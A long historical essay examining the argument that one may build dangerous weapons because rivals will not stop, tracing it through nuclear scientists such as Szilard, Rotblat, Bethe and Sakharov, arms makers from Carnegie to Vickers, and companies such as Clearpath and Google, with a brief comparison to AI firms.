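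Chemists in Berlin found in December 1938 that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium atom. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released more than one new neutron. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their findings on this question secret. Enrico Fermi, who was studying it at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" but later agreed to accept a majority decision. In February 1939 Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was the only other one doing this kind of experiment.

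By early April Szilard and his friends had most of the support they needed for their plan to delay publishing fission research. Journals would accept papers as usual, so scientists would still get credit for their discoveries, but would not print them until it was safe. The Columbia physicists were holding back their papers, a laboratory in Washington had promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists backed the plan. Joliot's group, which had reported in March that fission releases neutrons, cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. In late April it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

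The French had several reasons. They believed in open science, they needed recognition to raise money, and they thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, especially since it seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Joliot's correspondence with Szilard shows that he accepted an agreement in principle, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory that might take up the question.

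So the French gave great weight to premise 2 of the conditional defence, that others will not stop. The premise was largely false of the laboratories Szilard had approached, which were waiting for Joliot, but it was true of German and Soviet physicists, whom nobody had asked to stop and who could have done the experiment themselves. But publication soon led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments to uranium, and it may have led Soviet physicists to do the same. Weart thinks Szilard's scheme had come "within an inch of success".

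In 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague finally made him agree. German physicists overestimated how many neutrons carbon absorbs, gave up on it, and never obtained enough heavy water, which they tried to use instead. Fermi's figure might have shown them their mistake. A few laboratories could therefore hold back a rival that had agreed to nothing, so restraint by some is not always futile. However, these laboratories continued their work and withheld only their publications.

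According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein in July 1939 because they feared that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt helped to start the American project. When the government was slow to act, Einstein wrote again. *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) reproduces this second letter, in which he mentions that Szilard's papers on chain reactions will appear "unless they are held up". Szilard had begged others not to publish and had asked the journal to delay his own papers, but he was now using the prospect of their publication to hurry the government.

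### After Germany's defeat

Szilard chose to help build the bomb because he believed Germany would not stop working on one. The German army started a uranium project in 1939, but by 1942 German officials had decided against an all-out attempt to make a bomb. Szilard's belief was reasonable when he adopted it, but it was false throughout the wartime work of the Los Alamos laboratory, which opened in 1943 to design the American bomb.

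After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the debate about what to do next was liveliest at the project's Chicago laboratory, which had largely solved its main problems and worked at a slower pace than Los Alamos, according to the CERN Courier. Scientists at Los Alamos were still rushing to finish the bomb and had less time to question why they were building it.

In June a committee at Chicago that included Szilard sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The committee explained that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so fast. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust any later American proposal to abolish such weapons. They suggested showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

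Franck and his colleagues also argued, for readers who thought an agreement was impossible, that the first explosion would start an arms race and that the United States should delay that race until it had built up a larger lead. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and six weeks after the United States tested its own.

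The government's advisers decided on 21 June that there was no alternative to using the bomb. Szilard then drafted a petition asking the president to rule out atomic attacks in the present phase of the war, as Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest*. *A Petition to the President of the United States*, the milder version that he and 69 others signed on 17 July, accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb if Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and still refused them. President Truman did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project, probably to punish them.

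The bomb was secret, so the signers could appeal to Truman only because they had worked on it. This gives some support to premise 4, that taking part does some good. But their access gave them no influence over Truman, who never read their appeal, and the general in charge of the project treated them as a security problem.

### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir he published in 1985, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day in the war against Germany. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for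 Britain on Christmas Eve.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had given the same reason for joining, but they stayed. Most often, he says, they stayed out of scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these people had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

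The scientists' defence depended on a rival building the bomb, and this is a rare case in which the rival stopped. Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. This does not mean that everyone who stayed had been insincere about Germany. The war with Japan gave them another reason, which some of them believed, and those who wanted a say in how the government used the bomb had to stay to get one. But some stayed out of curiosity or fear for their careers, which no one had offered as reasons for starting. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the scientists there began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan (quoted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

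Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure far more complicated than his memoir suggests, "but no less noble". Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he left because of the intelligence about Germany, not because of Groves's remark. That account makes him a better example of someone who kept to the original condition.

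Joseph Rotblat's resignation from the Manhattan Project had no effect on the project, partly because nobody heard the reason for it. Security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Poland with secrets for the Soviets. They withdrew the charge but forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Forty years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

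### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led some American scientists and politicians to demand a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb alone. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue the programme. Their chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed Los Alamos during the war.

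All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee's 1949 meeting opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Most wanted the United States to make an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon, while the others wanted that commitment to depend on the Soviet response to a proposal to renounce it.

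Oppenheimer and five colleagues signed the majority annex. They wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", because it might become a weapon of genocide. They knew that the Soviets might build one anyway, but argued that an American programme would not deter them and that America's atomic bombs would be a sufficient answer to a Soviet attack. They also hoped to set an example that would put some limits on war.

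Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement in stronger language, calling the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to announce that developing it would be wrong, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to do so. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test, and the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs if a country cheated. Fermi later said he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born".

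Fermi and Rabi's annex condemned the Super more severely than the majority's did, yet their position was conditional. This is odd, because a weapon that is evil in any light is no less evil when a rival refuses to give it up. Their annex leaves open what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused. The majority opposed the Super regardless of the Soviet answer, and rejected premise 3, which holds that stopping alone changes little or makes things worse.

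The committee opposed the Super, but the same report recommended making more nuclear material and more atomic weapons for use on the battlefield. York notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Super was the only nuclear weapon the committee opposed. The majority were also less absolute than their annex sounds. Under a lawyer's questioning in 1954, at the hearing that ended his career as a government adviser, Oppenheimer said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he then had to admit that the annex used the word "never".

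Supporters of the Super argued that the Soviets would eventually succeed, and that giving it up would make the United States a second-class power or amount to surrender. At the meeting where Truman made his decision, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. His advisers said yes, and he concluded that the United States had no choice. He announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead. But a rival's ability to build a weapon does not show that one must build it too, and the committee had written several pages on that question.

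Scientists made one more attempt in 1952, when a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first test of a hydrogen bomb and proposing a ban on such tests to the Soviet Union. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, took the idea to the secretary of state. A ban would have been easy to police from a distance, and it would have been harder to propose once only the United States had tested. The government refused. The test, called Mike, took place on 1 November, three days before a presidential election, and had the force of 10 million tons of TNT.

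### Bethe joins the work he had opposed

Bethe had also advised against the crash programme. After Truman's announcement, he attacked the hydrogen bomb in a *Scientific American* article, quoted in *In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005). He agreed that it might be better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but wrote that in a war fought with hydrogen bombs, Americans would lose both, along with their human values.

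Within months of opposing the hydrogen bomb, Hans Bethe was working on it. According to Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried in Physics Today (2005), he hoped at first to show that it was impossible. That would have been the best outcome for an opponent of the bomb, because neither side could have built one. Enrico Fermi, who had written against the bomb in 1949, joined in the calculations, and in 1950 he and Stanislaw Ulam found that the existing design would fail. In early 1951 Ulam and Edward Teller, the bomb's keenest advocate, thought of one that would work. Bethe assumed that Soviet physicists would think of it too, and he took charge of the theoretical work.

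Bethe later explained, "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would." He also thought he might still be a force for disarmament if he stayed around Los Alamos. The first defence was probably true, since Teller and Ulam had made the crucial invention without him and the government was determined to go on. But Bethe was one of the best theoretical physicists alive, so his replacement would probably have been slower.

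Hans Bethe hoped to be a force for disarmament, but it is hard to judge whether he succeeded. In 1957 he became one of President Eisenhower's science advisers. He chaired the panel that designed the first system for verifying a test ban, which prepared the way for talks with the Soviets. In 1968 he and Richard Garwin published an article showing how decoys could defeat a planned American missile defence. The article helped turn Congress against the system, and in 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit such defences.

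Few scientists have done as much for arms control as Hans Bethe, but it isn't clear how much of his influence came from working on the hydrogen bomb. He had already been a leading figure in the wartime atomic bomb project and had explained how the sun produces energy, which later won him a Nobel Prize. The government might have sought his advice anyway. But it revoked the security clearance of Oppenheimer, whose opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him, so Bethe might also have lost his access if he had refused to work on it.

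Bethe was never comfortable with his choice. In a secret 1954 account of the project, he called the hydrogen bomb "a calamity" and said the government should have explored an agreement with the Soviets before going ahead. In the 1980s he said the bomb had been unnecessary, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*. He said his reasons for joining had seemed quite logical, but "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist".

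In 1995, at the age of 88, Hans Bethe called on scientists in every country to stop creating, developing, improving and making nuclear weapons. He wrote in *Letter from Nobel Laureate* that individual scientists could influence events by "withholding their skills". In 1951 he had thought that if he withheld his own skills, somebody else would do the work.

Circumstances explain part of the change. By 1995 the United States and Russia were dismantling weapons, so refusing to work on them no longer risked leaving a rival ahead. He was also addressing all scientists at once, and they could not be replaced as a single physicist who refused might be. The appeal met some of the same difficulty as Szilard's in 1939. A colleague took it to a conference in Hiroshima held by Pugwash, the disarmament movement that Rotblat had helped to found. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1995),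 all but one of the Pugwash Council members present endorsed it, but the movement itself had never issued such an appeal.

### Sakharov and parity

Andrei Sakharov had less choice than Bethe. In 1948, when he was 27, the Soviet government assigned him to a Moscow group studying the hydrogen bomb, and within months he proposed a design. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that he had no real say in the matter, but that the energy he put into the work was his own. He thought peace depended on the two sides having equal weapons. He later described his outlook in those years as almost a mirror image of Teller's.

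After 1950, Sakharov knew that the United States intended to build a hydrogen bomb, because Truman had announced it. It is much less certain that parity kept the peace. No nuclear war followed, but nobody can show that this was because both sides had hydrogen bombs. Oppenheimer's committee had thought that atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, though this was easier to believe in the United States, which had several times as many atomic bombs as the Soviet Union.

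Nuclear testing changed Sakharov's mind about part of his work. In a paper published in 1958, he estimated how many people the radioactive carbon from nuclear explosions would kill. He assumed that risk is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses. Each person's risk is then tiny, but the carbon lasts for thousands of years and reaches everyone. Including other kinds of fallout, he estimated about 10,000 deaths per megaton, or half a million from the roughly 50 megatons that countries had already tested. He could not name any of the victims, but like Glover in his example of the bandits and the beans, he did not think this made the harm less real.

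Andrei Sakharov objected to nuclear tests several times while working on the Soviet bomb project. In 1958 he persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to fly to Crimea and ask Nikita Khrushchev not to resume testing. Khrushchev refused. At a meeting in July 1961, Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note saying that new tests would endanger the talks on a ban, and Khrushchev told him in front of the other guests to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work on a 50-megaton bomb, which the Soviet Union exploded that October. In 1962 he tried to prevent one of two nearly identical tests because he estimated that it would kill a great many people for almost no military benefit. When it went ahead, he put his head on his desk and wept.

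Sakharov thought he had succeeded once. In 1962 he urged the Soviet minister in charge of nuclear weapons to take up an earlier American proposal for a test ban that exempted underground tests, because the problem of verifying those had blocked every agreement. The 1963 treaty took that form, and Sakharov was proud of his part in it. But the United States had been offering such a treaty for years, and Khrushchev may have agreed to it without his advice.

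### If the United States had held back in 1949

Everyone who argued about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had to guess what Stalin would do. The Soviet government had ordered work on it in June 1948, more than a year before Oppenheimer's committee met, and Sakharov proposed his design in autumn 1948. Soviet physicists also knew of early American ideas from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The government ordered them to build an actual weapon on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The announcement may have hastened that order, but the Soviet programme had already begun.

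Sakharov thought nothing could have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb project. He wrote that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw it, understood what the weapon could do, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued either way. At the time he knew only the scientists' side of the programme, but he had met Beria, and no later evidence contradicts him. If he was right, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have failed.

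The majority's advice could still have been sound, because it did not depend on Stalin following the American example. York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, tried to work out what would have happened if the United States had given up the Super and the Soviets had not. He assumed that the Americans would have kept improving their atomic bombs, and that the Soviet test of August 1953, which involved some fusion, would have prompted an American crash programme.

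| Case | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| American restraint, worst plausible case | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |
| American restraint, most probable case | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the Soviets would have been ahead by a few months. York thinks this would not have mattered, because it takes years to get from a first test to a large stock of weapons, and the United States could produce them faster. The United States also had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, more than 30 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He concludes that the disaster supporters of the Super predicted would almost surely not have happened.

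York's most probable case looks weaker than his worst case. He expected a long Soviet delay without the Mike test, because Mike had shown the Soviets that a better design existed and its fallout may have given them clues about it. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected snow to look for such fallout, but a chemist accidentally poured the sample down the drain. Soviet physicists apparently found the design without those clues. Knowing that Mike had worked may still have spurred them on, so some delay without the test remains plausible.

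York also admits that luck would have played a part. The best possible result of American restraint was that neither country would have had the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were both more interested in arms control, were in power. He puts the chance of an agreement at much less than even, but thinks it was worth a small risk. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike, and Beria fell from power that summer. Sakharov's judgement of those two men is therefore weak evidence of how the Soviet government would have responded later in 1953 if the United States had postponed Mike and kept the offer of a ban open. Nobody in Washington could have known how soon they would be gone, but a short postponement has little downside because circumstances can change in the meantime.

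Supporters of the hydrogen bomb were probably right that the Soviets would not stop, but wrong to think this settled whether the United States should build it. Truman's reasoning left out how much worse off the country would have been if it had waited.

### What insiders could change

Scientists inside the programmes had the most influence on technical questions. Governments listened to Bethe about whether instruments could detect a test and whether decoys would defeat a missile defence. They listened much less when scientists said that a weapon should not exist or should not be used. The Franck Report, Szilard's petition and the advice of Oppenheimer's committee all failed to change American decisions, and Sakharov failed to persuade Khrushchev not to test.

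Insiders who wanted to limit nuclear weapons could do a good deal with their technical expertise, but so could colleagues who opposed those limits. When a complete test ban seemed within reach, Teller and his colleagues showed that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. Bethe checked the idea and had to agree that it was right in principle. The Americans then demanded more inspections than the Soviets would accept, and underground tests continued.

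A veteran of the American weapons programme told the Nuclear Museum that designers had at one stage driven the arms race more than presidents had, by always suggesting that the other side might get something first. He never sensed that several of his best-known colleagues saw the work as a dirty job that somebody had to do. If he is right, designers sometimes argued that the other side would build a weapon anyway in order to win support for their own work.

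Scientists could still have influence after they left weapons work. In the 1950s Rotblat met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust that an American test dropped on a fishing boat. From those results, and without secret information, Rotblat worked out that the bomb was far dirtier than the public knew. He later organised the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West could talk, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the movement in 1995. Sakharov became far better known after he lost his place in the weapons programme because of an essay he wrote in 1968, though by then he was campaigning on many issues besides the bomb.

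### Where private companies differ

The scientists who joined the bomb project before 1945 feared that Hitler would get the bomb during a war he had started. An AI company whose rival releases a better model faces no comparable threat. A government may reasonably worry about a hostile state, but a company can't claim the same wartime urgency when it competes with another firm in the same city.

State orders excuse some of the scientists more than others. Sakharov lived under Stalin, and refusing an assignment could have ruined him. Nobody could force Bethe, a professor, to return to Los Alamos, but he chose to. The heads of AI companies have more freedom than either. Bethe could withdraw only his own work, but a chief executive can stop a whole project. A chief executive who argues that somebody else would build it anyway therefore has to mean another company, not a colleague.

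The scientists also had little to gain financially. An interviewee told the Nuclear Museum that even DuPont, the chemical company that produced plutonium for the wartime project, took a fee of one dollar a year and a guarantee against claims, because it did not want people to call it a merchant of death again. Szilard's colleagues doubted his warning because he had taken out a patent. Listeners have much better grounds to suspect companies that warn about AI while selling it.

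AI companies have a stronger case than the physicists in one respect, because they can point to medicines and other benefits of their technology. Oppenheimer's committee wrote that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseeable use except as a weapon, so a physicist who built it could cite only the harm of letting someone else have it first. But the benefits of AI are a reason to want the technology, so they give the least support to builders who publicly say that everyone should stop making it.

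## Arms manufacturers who spoke for peace

Bethe and Sakharov could have earned a living without the arms race, but an arms manufacturer who speaks for peace earns money from every order and stands to lose some of that income if peace comes.

Arms manufacturers who spoke for peace meant different things by it. Some wanted governments to end or limit the arms trade, including the manufacturers' own part in it. Others expected their weapons to end war by making it too terrible to fight. A third group had nothing against peace but thought how a weapon was used was the customer's business. Only the first group needs the conditional defence, because the second doesn't think everyone should stop making the weapons and the third doesn't think it has anything to defend.

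### Carnegie's armour plate

Andrew Carnegie, the steelmaker, came closest to wanting the arms trade limited, and he already publicly opposed war when he began to supply the US Navy. In 1887 the Navy ordered armour from the Bethlehem Iron Company at an average of $538.76 a ton, but the first plates did not arrive until August 1891, according to a US Congress document. *Armor Plate for the Navy* recounts that in 1890 the Navy Secretary, Benjamin Tracy, concluded that he had to persuade a second steelmaker to make armour. That November Carnegie's company agreed to make 6,000 tons, worth about $3.2 million at Bethlehem's average price.

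Carnegie had been interested for months, so he was less reluctant than this suggests. The archive record *Carnegie asks about Homestead's ability to produce armor plates* describes a letter of January 1890 in which he asked whether his works near Pittsburgh could meet the Navy's specifications. He also could not easily claim that somebody else would have made the armour, because the Navy needed more than it had ordered from Bethlehem, which had yet to deliver any. His entry therefore probably put armoured ships to sea sooner.

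Carnegie's usual defence was that guns kill people while armour protects the sailors behind it. Armour does protect sailors, but a battleship exists to carry guns, and armour lets it survive long enough to fire them. The defence is also weaker for a company that sells to several navies. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation he endowed, cites his biographer David Nasaw's view that the company made millions from American battleships while Carnegie campaigned for naval disarmament. The company also opened an office in St Petersburg to supply the tsar's navy.

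A manufacturer who defends armour because it protects sailors has a duty to make it well. In 1893 workers at Homestead told the Navy, through a lawyer, that managers had hidden holes in the plates, falsified records of how the steel had been treated, and secretly re-treated plates that inspectors had chosen for testing. The Navy upheld the main charges, and President Cleveland set a penalty of about $140,000. The company maintained that its armour was sound, but a House committee concluded in 1894 that the frauds had endangered seamen's lives. Carnegie had written from Switzerland in October 1892 about getting the Navy to accept armour that was equally effective but easier to make. That was legitimate to negotiate, but his managers had instead cheated on the existing specifications.

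Carnegie sold his company in 1901 and spent much of his remaining life campaigning for arbitration and against the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany. In December 1910 he gave $10 million to set up a fund to hasten the abolition of war. According to the Carnegie Corporation, people said that President Taft had proposed arbitration in a speech that year partly to offset the opposition of "Carnegie and other peace cranks" to four new battleships.

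The gift was large and brought Carnegie nothing except reputation, so it is good evidence that he meant what he said about war. But by then he had no armour business to lose. He accepted the Navy's contract in 1890, when his company earned most of its money from rails and structural steel and he could have afforded to refuse.

### Nobel's hope for a terrible weapon

Alfred Nobel's dynamite was mainly useful to miners and builders, but he also invented a smokeless powder for guns and bought the Swedish arms maker Bofors in 1894. Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian novelist who worked for him briefly in Paris in 1876, became one of Europe's best-known peace campaigners and wrote to him until he died.

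Nobel's most famous remark to Suttner was "My factories may well put an end to war before your congresses". He expected nations to recoil from war once two armies could destroy each other in an instant. Andrews, writing for History.com, quotes the remark from a letter of 1890, but Suttner's memoirs present it as something Nobel said in conversation. She is also the only source for his wish, at their first meeting, to invent a substance or machine so destructive that it would make war impossible, which she published more than thirty years later. It is also unclear whether he wrote or said "Inform me, convince me, and I'll do something great for the movement". ScandAsia's *How 'Merchant of Death' Became a Champion of Peace* quotes it from a letter, while other accounts have him saying it aloud. Suttner had no obvious reason to invent any of this, but she was a campaigner remembering a famous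 convert, which may have influenced her account.

Nobel's plan for a peace prize is better documented. Nobel Prize's *Bertha von Suttner* dates the letter in which he told her about it to January 1893. Ganga Library's *Bertha von Suttner* reproduces another passage, quoted by Suttner, in which he proposed that all states pledge to act together against any aggressor. This plan for coordinated restraint would need no new weapon.

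Nobel's forecast about his factories proved wrong at first. Between 1914 and 1918, high explosives killed millions of soldiers, and the armies kept fighting. Nuclear weapons come much closer to what he described, and the states that have them have avoided all-out war with one another, though none has disbanded its army. Even if he was right, his theory justifies only weapons that both sides have, since having a weapon the other side lacks gives a state a reason to attack.

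Nobel had told Suttner that his factories would end war sooner than peace congresses, but he does not seem to have trusted this theory completely. He bought Bofors about a year after the letter about the prize, yet his will rewarded people who worked to reduce armies and hold peace congresses.

### Ford and the identity of the buyer

Henry Ford reportedly said in 1915 that he would sooner burn down his factory than supply the war in Europe. That December he chartered a liner and sailed to Norway with a party of campaigners who hoped that neutral countries could mediate. He fell ill and started for home within a week of landing, but he paid for a conference of neutral citizens in Stockholm until early 1917.

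After the United States broke off relations with Germany in February 1917, Ford offered his factories to the government and promised to run them without profit. The factories made ambulances, aircraft engine parts and submarine chasers. Historians have found no record that he handed his war profits to the Treasury.

Ford changed his position because his own country had entered the war and he now thought that helping it win was the quickest way to peace, not because he had learned anything new about weapons or rival manufacturers. That is a respectable view, but in 1915 he had sounded as though he would refuse any customer. He again distinguished between his own country and others in June 1940, when he vetoed an order for Rolls-Royce aircraft engines because most of them were for Britain. Packard, another American carmaker, took the order within about three months and eventually built more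 than 55,000 of the engines. Ford's refusal therefore caused only a short delay, though it came when Britain urgently needed the engines. His company went on to build thousands of bombers for the United States.

### What the inquiries of the 1930s heard

Many people in the 1930s blamed arms makers for the First World War. A US Senate committee under Gerald Nye held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the Senate's own history. In Britain, a Royal Commission sat in public 22 times in 1935 and 1936.

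Some witnesses disclaimed responsibility. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014) recounts how Charles Craven, managing director of Vickers, told the Royal Commission that his products were no more dangerous than any others. He said a gun had never injured him, but he had once nearly lost an eye to a Christmas cracker. Harry McGowan, chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), said "I am not a purist in these things" to explain why he had sold chemicals to both Japan and China during their conflict.

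Louis Driggs, an American gun maker, argued that refusing to sell arms would make no difference. According to Press Association's *Sale of Armaments*, he told the Nye Committee that only six countries produced munitions and 36 or 37 wanted to buy them. "They are going to buy in some place," he said, so America should get its share. His figures partly undermine his argument, because an agreement among six governments could have closed most of the market.

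During the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, Vickers supplied one side and ICI the other. By November 1934, 28 exporting countries had agreed to observe an arms embargo that Britain had proposed, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Arms Manufacture* (1934). The embargo came more than two years into the war, and an American grand jury indicted the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright for breaking it. Still, an arms salesman could no longer assume that every rival was free to sell.

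The no-difference argument also assumes that customers have already decided how much to buy. The Nye Committee's findings (1936) contain considerable evidence that sales led to further sales. After selling Peru a huge order, a Vickers agent reportedly boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as much. Boeing's agent in China sold ten planes to the government in Canton and noted that this was "quite a stimulant" for selling to the rival government in Nanking. The president of Electric Boat, which built submarines, saw that arming Peru would not ensure victory and would tend "to bring conflict to a point", but his company made the sale anyway. The harm might have been similar if a rival had made these sales, but an agent who plays two customers against each other can't say that he is only meeting their demand.

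The committee found no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and found that some had opposed almost all such proposals. Du Pont's representatives made their objections known before the 1925 Geneva conference on the arms trade, and later remarked that its convention would not hamper manufacturers "materially". In 1933 the industry worked against an arms embargo bill that the Senate had already passed without opposition. A senator had the bill reconsidered and killed it, and the companies thanked him. The War Department had also opposed the bill. Time's *Men of Arms (Cont'd)* describes a letter from a chemical company's files suggesting that the American Legion, the veterans' organisation, could be induced to lobby against the bill. The Legion's chief lobbyist denied having done so.

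Most of these companies had never praised the limits they fought, so they were self-interested without being hypocrites. Vickers comes closer to hypocrisy. In 1930 its chairman, Herbert Lawrence, said that no government could risk giving up private arms production without absolute evidence that every other nation had cut its own to match, according to The Spectator's *Vickers* (1930). Nobody could have met that condition, though it sounds like an opening for coordinated restraint. *Arms Inquiry* reports that Lawrence later told the Royal Commission that the ideals behind the prejudice against arms makers "must command sympathy". Craven had been writing to Electric Boat about "Geneva or some other fancy Covenant" and the risk that some "troublesome organisation" would upset the business in large submarines. When a commissioner questioned him about the letters, she asked whether Vickers opposed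 organisations that might make the world feel secure. He replied that he did not admit that armament firms created wars, according to the Manawatu Times' *Not Very Profitable* (1936).

The Nye Committee did not find that arms makers had started wars on their own. Its members all agreed that bribery was common in foreign sales, but they split four to three in favour of nationalising the industry, according to Press Association's *Munition Makers*. The Royal Commission was not persuaded that British firms had stirred up war scares or bribed British officials. It rejected a state monopoly but asked for much stricter government control.

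Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that the Commission had found little because it had hardly looked. Two of its members had spent a few hours in the files of Vickers-Armstrongs and had still found a plan to bribe a foreign head of state with £50,000. Thomas Inskip, the minister who replied, defended the Commission's judgement and argued, in a government's version of "better us than them", that a British export ban would drive the trade to countries with looser controls (Hansard, 1937). He also pointed out that Noel-Baker had wanted Britain to arm the Spanish government in its civil war. This was a fair objection, since an embargo can leave the victim of an attack without weapons.

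Inskip's argument depends on British controls stopping some sales, because a seller who claims to be more careful than others has to turn away some customers they would accept. Yet when the Commission asked for a stricter licensing system, the government mostly refused. British Official Wireless' *Partial Acceptance* reports that the government agreed to end unrestricted export licences only for military aircraft and for bayonets, swords and lances.

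### Clearpath and Google

In August 2014, the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics promised, without waiting for its rivals, not to build robots that could choose and attack people without human control. It also called for an international ban on them. It continued to sell its military customers robots for work such as reconnaissance and logistics. These sales were consistent with its promise because it had objected to one kind of weapon, not to armies.

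Clearpath acknowledged that its refusal might lose it future business, but it gave up no existing product. It later did well in factory robots, and Rockwell Automation bought it in 2023. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers joined Clearpath in promising not to arm their general-purpose robots. But the year before, the American company Ghost Robotics had let a partner mount a rifle on its robot dog. Clearpath's refusal cost it little and helped establish a norm among companies that mostly sell to civilians, but it did little to restrain companies that want the military market.

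Google had more to lose. In June 2018, after its staff protested against the drone contract, it promised not to develop AI for weapons, though it would still work with armed forces in other ways. That October it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and also that it lacked some required certifications, so conscience can't fully explain the withdrawal. The Pentagon later cancelled that contract, and in 2022 Google won a share of its replacement.

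Microsoft and Amazon, Google's largest competitors, said publicly that they would keep serving the American military, and Palantir became the main contractor for the drone programme Google had left. Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained the change in a blog post that cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The following year, Hassabis backed Amodei's call to slow down.

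Competition can't be the whole explanation, because Google's rivals were already taking military work in 2018. Google could reply that the competition had become more dangerous since then, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI. That may justify the change. But the 2018 promise, like Ford's, had sounded unconditional, and the public learned that it had a condition only when the company relied on it. A company that intends to keep such a promise only while the world is fairly peaceful should say so at the start.

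### What profit adds

Craven told the Royal Commission that arms manufacture was "not a very profitable business, taken in all". Vickers's accounts partly support his claim. Between 1930 and 1934 it made a profit of about £2.8 million on arms sales of £32.1 million, or just under 9%. American shipbuilders did much better, making between about 22% and 37% on six cruisers, according to the Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936).

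Such profits give a company a financial interest in seeing restraint fail, even if it says it wants restraint. When governments met at Geneva in 1927 to limit their navies, the three largest American shipyards had $53.7 million in cruiser orders that an agreement would have cut. At the margins above, those orders carried roughly $10 million to $14 million in profit. The shipbuilders had an agent at Geneva, William Shearer, who claimed credit when the conference failed. The public learned about him in 1929, when he sued his employers for more pay. He probably exaggerated his influence, because Britain and the United States already disagreed about cruisers, but even a small chance of preventing an agreement was worth his fee to the companies.

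Profit also affects what people in a company hope for. In a letter that the Nye Committee quoted, a tear-gas salesman wrote, "A fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living." Bethe, a physicist who feared the hydrogen bomb, was glad when the calculations went badly. But a company's managers may sincerely want an arms agreement and still have to explain to shareholders why the orders have stopped.

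Taking away the profit would not end the problem, since Soviet laboratories developed weapons without shareholders. Maurice Hankey, the civil servant who argued hardest for private arms makers before the Royal Commission, said he had never had any contact with the industry, but he believed that abolishing it would be disastrous for the defence of the empire.

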